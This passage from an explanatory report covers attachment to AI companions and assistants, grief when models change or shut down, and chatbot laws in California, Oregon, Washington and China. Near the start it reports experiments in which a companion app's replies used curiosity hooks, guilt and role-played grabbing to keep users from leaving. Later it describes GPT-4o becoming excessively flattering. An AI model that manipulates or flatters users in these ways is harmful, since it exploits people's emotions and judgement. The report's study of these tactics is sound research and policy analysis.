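| A plain goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says there is one more thing to tell the user | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Asks why the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
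| Says it exists solely for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the plain goodbye. The paper's headline figure is up to 14 times more engagement, but only the number of messages rose by close to that much. Time rose about sixfold at most, or 82 extra seconds. The most effective reply had an advantage because Jessie announced that there was one more thing to say and then didn't say it, so anyone who wanted to know had to write back.

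The researchers' analysis suggested that people stayed out of curiosity after the "one more thing" reply and out of anger after the others, not because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had written back. Three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% did so politely or softened their exit. One person whom Jessie had grabbed by the arm offered to talk again after eight that evening.

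The experiments are therefore better evidence of how to delay people than of how to make them attached. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to require much of a relationship. It also did the company no measurable damage. When asked, people recognised it as manipulative, but they were no more likely to want to leave the app than after a neutral reply. The clingier replies kept people for less time and put many of them off.

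De Freitas argues that companions present themselves as needing care as well as giving it, so users start to feel responsible for them. This fits with HAABI, which counts comforting the AI as a sign of a bond. But in the experiment, guilt did not explain why people stayed, and of the five replies, the one in which Jessie said it existed only for the user kept people for the shortest time. The researchers had expected guilt to matter little after a single short conversation. A companion that seems needy might have a different effect on someone who has used it for years, so a proper test of the argument would have to study established users.

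De Freitas and colleagues didn't test assistants, so their work doesn't show whether assistants do the same thing less often. An assistant that ends every answer by offering to make a chart also gives the user a reason to continue. But unlike with Jessie's reply, the user can see what they would get, and the offer doesn't suggest that leaving would hurt anyone.

### Attachment to characters on Character.AI

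Character.AI differs from both Replika and ChatGPT because most of its users talk to characters that other people made. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of characters at about 18 million by 2025, many of them based on films, games and celebrities. Users often take on an invented identity too.

Ma and colleagues analysed 22,374 discussions from Character.AI's main Reddit forum, using a language model to help identify themes. People came to the product for reasons including company and a love of particular fictional worlds. The emotional effects included attachment and embarrassment. The researchers describe users as both performers and directors, who play a part in a scene while deciding how it should go.

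This makes attachment harder to recognise than on Replika. A teenager who spends two hours writing a farewell between a knight and a dragon may be upset because the scene is sad, as a novelist can cry over a chapter. Someone else may return to the same character every night because it comforts them. Both could post that a chat had left them in tears. Reddit posts also can't show how common either experience is.

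Character.AI's characters can be cold or even cruel, and people still choose them, so constant warmth and agreement can't be the only qualities that draw people into long conversations with an AI. In a story, a character who resists the user can be more interesting than one who gives in, and the user can always rewrite the scene. Users wouldn't get the same enjoyment from an assistant that was cold about a real quarrel with their manager.

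### When a companion changes or disappears

In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role play without warning, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. Many paying adults in other countries also lost the feature. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit. Before the change, users wrote 23 negative and 24 positive posts a day. Afterwards they wrote 141 negative and 60 positive posts a day, and the mood stayed worse for nearly a month.

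The paper attributes the grief to a sense that the companion was no longer the same individual. People who saw a break in its identity were more likely to mourn it and to think less of the new version. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) suggests that users may judge whether an AI is still the same by certain recognisable traits. They can explain away an update that changes one trait, but if several change at once, they may conclude that the original is gone.

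De Freitas and his colleagues later compared Replika's change with the arrival of GPT-5 in ChatGPT, which led to the protests over GPT-4o. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that they analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update.

| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
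| Mentions of mental health among posts expressing attachment-related loss | About 20% | About 15% |

Users of both Replika and ChatGPT wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. The researchers found a stronger reaction to Replika's change and think this reflects the product's focus on intimacy. That explanation is likely, but the size of the difference is uncertain. In the 2024 analysis of Replika, the average daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points, slightly less than the 13-point rise for ChatGPT. The two analyses covered different sets of posts, and the comparison seems to depend on which posts researchers count.

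The forums also attract different people. Almost everyone who posts about Replika has a companion, while a ChatGPT forum also draws people annoyed about code or usage limits. The last row of the table partly avoids this problem because it covers only people who had expressed a loss. Among them, mentions of mental health, such as "depressed" and "can't cope", were nearly as common for the assistant as for the companion. Some of these writers may have been depressed long before the update. Even so, the kind of product seems to matter less once a user is grieving.

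When Soulmate closed in September 2023, its users lost the whole app rather than a single feature or personality. The communication researcher Jaime Banks collected accounts from them, and AIBM cites her work as evidence of dependency and withdrawal-like symptoms when companion services shut down. People with no strong feelings had less reason to describe the closure to a researcher, so these accounts can't show how many users suffered. The closure also differed in practice from the loss of GPT-4o, after which ChatGPT users still had an assistant that could write their emails.

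Other companion services have had similar disruptions. A 2026 study of 30 of them, described in *Identity Continuity*, found that people in online communities immediately expressed more anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts. Several reactions were worse when users felt the relationship had been broken off or had little help with the transition.

How people interpret the change may matter more than what the company did. A summary of an MIT Media Lab paper, *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, reports that many users see the companion as separate from the company and the software. They can therefore believe it still exists but is trapped or censored. If the loss seems reversible, they may keep trying to restore the old personality from saved chats. The paper drew on five communities, including the forum for people with AI partners, where ChatGPT accounted for most of the platforms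 identified. ChatGPT users who keep files to restore a partner's personality are acting much like Replika users who wait for the old Replika to return.

### Two routes to a bond

Companionship products differ from task-oriented assistants mainly in how the bond begins. A person who signs up for Replika in search of a girlfriend wants a relationship, and the company sells one. When someone who uses an assistant to write emails grows close to it, neither they nor the company planned the bond, which is a by-product of getting help. The companion user is more likely to recognise the relationship for what it is, because they set out to find one.

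A developer could make an assistant more businesslike and still keep it useful, but removing intimacy from a companion would take away what many customers had paid for, as happened with Replika.

How quickly the second route leads to a bond is unclear. Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, writes that many people turn to general-purpose chatbots for emotional support within a few days, often without meaning to. But asking for support is much less than having a bond, and Vera took about two years to fall in love with Claude. The Carnegie Mellon team is studying the process through court documents and simulated conversations. Court cases record some of the worst outcomes in detail but don't include people who confided in an assistant for a week and then lost interest.

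Some people come to companion products for reasons other than companionship, and some deliberately start relationships with general-purpose assistants. Most of the 18 people interviewed about befriending Replika had begun out of curiosity, and some people use Replika to help them write. Nearly four in ten of the forum posts that explained how a relationship with an AI had begun described a deliberate start, mostly in a community dominated by ChatGPT. Companies are also combining the two kinds of product. In July 2025, xAI added animated companions to Grok, its general-purpose assistant, including a flirtatious one called Ani.

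Events in China show how far task-oriented assistants and companionship products can overlap. On 15 July 2026, the day new rules on humanlike AI took effect, at least two mainstream chat platforms removed the characters that users had created. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that some users were left with an "emotional void". The Chinese news site Huxiu (2026) describes Cheng Yu, who runs a hotpot restaurant and used to message her AI partner after finishing work at about one in the morning. In her last message, she asked him to wait for her to come home, but it failed to send because the platform had deleted him. A graduate student couldn't export her chats because somebody else had created her partner's character.

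Some users who complained told Huxiu that they were defending their digital intellectual property and weren't emotionally dependent. Like some people who campaigned for GPT-4o, they had both a practical grievance and a personal one. Sorted by product, they would count as users of a general chat service, although many had gone there to find or make a partner.

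## What developers and lawmakers have changed

OpenAI saw signs of attachment to GPT-4o while still testing the model in 2024. Some testers became emotionally involved with the talking version, and one told it that this was their last day together, according to AllSides' *This is our last day together* (2024). In its report on the model, OpenAI warned of "emotional reliance" and traced part of the risk to what makes an assistant useful, its ability to complete tasks and remember details about the user. Later trials produced little evidence that memory causes closeness, at least over a few weeks.

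### Changes to how ChatGPT replies

OpenAI responded in part by changing what the model writes to people who seem attached. In an October 2025 post on sensitive conversations, it reported testing the model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance. A revised GPT-5 replied as intended in 97% of them, compared with 50% for the previous GPT-5. Experts also found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the revised model than from GPT-4o.

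These figures measure the model's replies against OpenAI's own definition of a good reply. If Marta, the invented accounts clerk, told ChatGPT that she preferred it to her friends, the revised model might answer kindly and encourage her to see them. That reply would get the same score whether she then rang her sister or found the advice patronising and carried on as before.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also describes how the company wants its models to behave, and the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it a formal framework for model behaviour. Outsiders can use the spec to hold OpenAI to a standard, but it can't show whether users are less dependent.

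Jang, who worked on model behaviour at OpenAI, proposed the more specific aim of "warmth without selfhood" in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*. An assistant designed this way would be kind without acting as if it had a life and feelings of its own. This might keep what users like and remove what misleads them. The UK trial by Kirk and colleagues can't show whether people would become less attached to an assistant that stayed warm but stopped claiming to have feelings, because it used a single control to vary both human-like claims and efforts to build a bond.

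OpenAI also lets users choose how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds. This respects differences in taste but may do little for the people most at risk, because they can choose the manner they find most appealing. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose between three versions of an assistant, more than half picked the one that agreed with them. In the long trials, researchers assigned the assistant's manner, so the results don't show what happens when users set it themselves. They also don't show the effect of OpenAI's practice of moving emotional conversations to another model.

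### Retiring a model people are fond of

OpenAI showed little sense of how some users felt when it first withdrew GPT-4o. As Wu recounts, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch of GPT-5. That November, a member of OpenAI's technical staff wrote publicly that he hoped the model would die soon.

By then OpenAI had promised not to remove old models without warning, and in February 2026 it gave about two weeks' notice. Software companies have long retired features that other people's programs depend on, and the research Wu reviews recommends first marking a feature as outdated, warning developers well in advance and telling them what to use instead. The last step is the hardest to copy with chatbots, because a programmer can replace one function with another that does the same job, but someone who misses GPT-4o's manner may find no equivalent.

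Even people who could reach the model through OpenAI's developer interface lost the version they knew best. OpenAI removed the regularly updated ChatGPT version from that interface on 17 February. When Wu wrote, the newest fixed version still available was from November 2024 and lacked several months of later changes.

Longer notice before a model is retired might let people say goodbye and move their work, or it might prolong their distress. OpenAI could test this by randomly giving subscribers either two weeks' or three months' notice, then asking both groups how they were coping some time after the model was gone.

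### Does California's SB 243 cover ChatGPT?

California's Senate Bill 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, regulates "companion chatbots". LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in ordinary language, gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, including by having human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship over several interactions.

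The law exempts three kinds of product:

- bots used only for purposes such as customer service, business operations, productivity or technical assistance
- video game characters that can discuss only the game, and not subjects such as mental health
- stand-alone voice-controlled speakers that don't sustain a relationship or tend to provoke emotional responses

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini seem to fall within the definition, because it depends on what a system can do, regardless of what the company sells it for, and people use these assistants for more than productivity. *The Rest of the West*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, also concludes that general-purpose chatbots could be covered. The think tank's earlier analysis, *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025), warned that companies would face continuing uncertainty about which chatbots are covered.

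The word "only" in the first exemption makes it unclear when assistants at work are covered. Suppose Marta lived in California and her firm supplied an assistant for spreadsheets and letters. If the exemption depends on how people actually use a bot, the assistant could lose it once she starts talking about her day. If the exemption depends on what the firm supplied the assistant for, what she tells it makes no difference.

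California's SB 243 has no rule about emotional dependence, so it offers limited help to an adult who is attached to a chatbot. The company must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would mistake it for a human, but this notice doesn't help someone who already knows that Claude is software and still can't sleep without saying goodnight to it. The company must also have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring people to crisis services. People who are injured because a company breaks the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

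### Stricter rules for children

California went much further for minors in September 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, so lawmakers presumably thought that definition covered ChatGPT. OpenAI evidently expected to be affected too. It strongly supported the bill in a letter to Newsom (OpenAI, 2026), and *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that companies such as OpenAI could be liable for failing to act.

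The main duties begin on 1 July 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), companies that let children use their chatbots must turn off children's notifications and limit their use to one hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the settings. Companies must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from claiming to have emotions, simulating romantic interest, using excessive flattery or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support.

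Memory between conversations must also be off by default. For 16- and 17-year-olds, a company may leave it on if effective controls stop it from weakening safety measures, for example by bringing up a dangerous subject again. This condition addresses a different concern from attachment. The DeepMind and UK trials measured how close adults felt to an AI, so they don't show whether remembering a teenager's earlier messages about self-harm would make the next conversation more dangerous.

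No one has tested the time limits in a comparable way. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, far below two hours. Lawmakers had to choose the two-hour limit without a trial that compared different limits, though it may be sensible for a child.

The rule on flattery changed as the bill moved through the legislature. *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a June version that would have banned "excessively sycophantic" replies, meaning those that validate what users want in order to keep them engaged, to a degree that impairs their judgement. The final law refers to praise or flattery out of proportion to the context. Such praise is easier to recognise, but the new wording may miss much harmful agreement. A chatbot can tell a teenager that she was right to cut off her best friend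 without praising her. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues found that this kind of agreement made adults less willing to repair a quarrel.

SB 1119 may also affect adults. A company that doesn't want to determine its users' ages can comply by giving everyone the children's protections. Adults would then have an assistant without memory until the company knew they were adults.

### Oregon, Washington and China

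Other governments have written rules on attachment more directly into law. Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) sets the Oregon and Washington laws beside California's. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains the Chinese measures.

| Law | In force from | What adults get | Rules aimed at attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
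| China's measures on human-like AI | 15 July 2026 | Notice that it is AI, and a reminder after every two hours of continuous use | For everyone: no inducing dependence by excessively catering to users |
| Oregon SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | Notice that it is AI, if a reasonable person would think otherwise | For minors: no simulated distress when they want to leave, and no simulated romantic interest |
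| Washington HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | Notice that it is AI, at the start and every three hours | For minors: no excessive praise meant to create attachment, and no prompting them to return for emotional support |

Oregon's definition is the narrowest of the three American ones. It covers systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and keeping up a personal dialogue. It might therefore exclude an assistant that only responds to feelings the user brings up, or a very warm one without memory. Yet people in the DeepMind trial grew closer to an AI that remembered nothing from one day to the next.

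Washington's exemption for workplace tools fits the evidence better. A productivity bot loses its exemption if it sustains a relationship and tends to provoke emotional responses. But Washington also defines a user as someone using the chatbot for personal purposes, so it would again be unclear whether the law covers an employee who confides in a work assistant.

The bans on guilt-inducing goodbyes target replies that De Freitas and colleagues found on companion apps. But the reply that delayed people longest in their experiment, a hint that there was one more thing to say, involves no distress or loneliness. Oregon's ban on appeals to guilt and sympathy probably wouldn't cover it. Washington's might, since it also covers statements designed to discourage breaks, but neither ban protects adults.

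China's rules apply to services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating in order to provide continuing emotional interaction. Xinhua (2026) reported that the rules exclude task-oriented AI such as work assistants, but the full text exempts work assistants and question-answering services only if they don't involve such interaction. An earlier draft, which CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* describes, covered emotional interaction even if it wasn't continuing. The final rules are therefore less likely than the draft to cover an assistant that offers Marta one sympathetic sentence, but they could still cover one she confides in every night. Latham & Watkins think the rules are unlikely to apply to foreign providers.

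According to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the measures, covered providers may not make it a goal of their service to replace human contact or create dependence. If they find that someone is becoming too dependent, they must display a prominent reminder that the replies come from AI. They must also let people leave at once and copy their chat records. The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but the authorities can also order a service to close.

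On the day the rules took effect, platforms deleted AI partners, and some users grieved. A law meant to reduce emotional dependence can unintentionally cause the sudden loss that dependent people find hardest. The measures require companies to give advance notice, where possible, when they end a service, but they don't specifically mention deleting one character or replacing one model.

Reminders that the user is talking to an AI are the most common measure in these laws, but none of the main trials assigned some people to receive them and others not to. The experiments with AI labels suggest that a reminder might weaken a bond slightly without making flattery less persuasive. Most people who are attached to an assistant already know that it is an AI.

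### Shi and colleagues' proposals

Shi and colleagues think the law should be based on what AI systems do in practice, and should address changes in people's habits over months as well as harm in a single conversation. Their first proposal is that laws like SB 243 should clearly cover general-purpose assistants. The evidence for this is strong. Most people in the UK survey who sought companionship or support from AI used these assistants, and the trials found effects on people's attachment and preferences even though none used a companion product.

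They also want companies to warn new users that the assistant may come to provide emotional support and make them less inclined to turn to people. The assistant would have to tell users when it detected that a task had turned into emotional support. Shi and colleagues argue that most people don't notice this shift, which fits what users say in interviews.

The notice would often appear at the wrong moment, however. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 conversations turn emotional, and that a detector catches 85% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

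30 × 0.85 = 25.5 correct notices

970 × 0.05 = 48.5 false ones

About two thirds of the notices would be false. These error rates are invented, but false notices would be a problem whenever most conversations aren't emotional. People would soon learn to ignore the notices, as they ignore cookie banners. If Marta had just admitted that she cried at work, even a correct notice that the conversation had become emotional might feel like a rebuke. The company would also have to analyse her private feelings to detect the shift. The Future of Privacy Forum raises a similar concern about SB 243, because looking for signs of suicidal thoughts may lead companies to keep sensitive records.

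The proposal to cap memory in emotional conversations has the weakest support, because memory added little to closeness in the short trials so far. A cap would also force people to explain a painful situation from the beginning each time. Limiting how much an assistant agrees with people would be more useful, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that an agreeing assistant weakened people's preference for taking problems to friends and family.

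Shi and colleagues would also stop companies from using engagement measures, such as time spent or return visits, to shape emotional support. OpenAI's experience in April 2025 gives this some support, although the signal that helped make GPT-4o too flattering came from users' ratings, not time spent. They also propose that assistants periodically suggest talking to a friend. A company could test these suggestions cheaply by showing them to a random half of willing users and asking both halves, some weeks later, whom they had confided in.

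Finally, Shi and colleagues want independent audits of whether heavy emotional use is associated with loneliness or less human contact. Lawmakers removed outside audits from an earlier draft of SB 243, and SB 1119 has brought them back for children's safety, but its audits check whether a company follows the law. The audits that Shi and colleagues propose would study the users themselves, but would find only correlations. Auditors would learn more about causes if they could require companies to vary a feature at random and publish the results.

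### The case against making assistants colder

Many people want a warm assistant, and the evidence that it harms them is modest. In the UK trial, people preferred the warm versions, and using them for a month did no detectable harm to emotional health. Adults are also free to choose relationships that others find odd or one-sided. Nobody asks the law to limit how often people turn to a pet or a novel for comfort.

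Cold replies carry risks too. A person who mentions despair while asking for help with a letter may be testing whether it's safe to say more. If the assistant gives a hotline number and returns to the letter, that person may not try again with anyone. A company that fears lawsuits has reason to prefer such a reply, because a court can more easily fault a long, kind conversation that ended badly than a short, correct one. Vague legal duties strengthen that incentive. CalChamber (2026), which led an industry coalition against an earlier version of SB 1119, objected that companies could hardly predict what would cause "psychological and emotional harm" to a hypothetical reasonable child, since children differ so much. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in 2025 because he thought it might unintentionally keep minors from using these products altogether.

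This case is strongest against rules that would make every assistant curt. It is weaker against rules on flattery or on pleading with people who want to leave, because an assistant can comfort someone without doing either. The argument from choice also does not fully apply to assistants, because someone like Marta never chose a companion. If she later decides she likes confiding in the assistant, that is her business, and a clear warning at the start would leave her free to do so.
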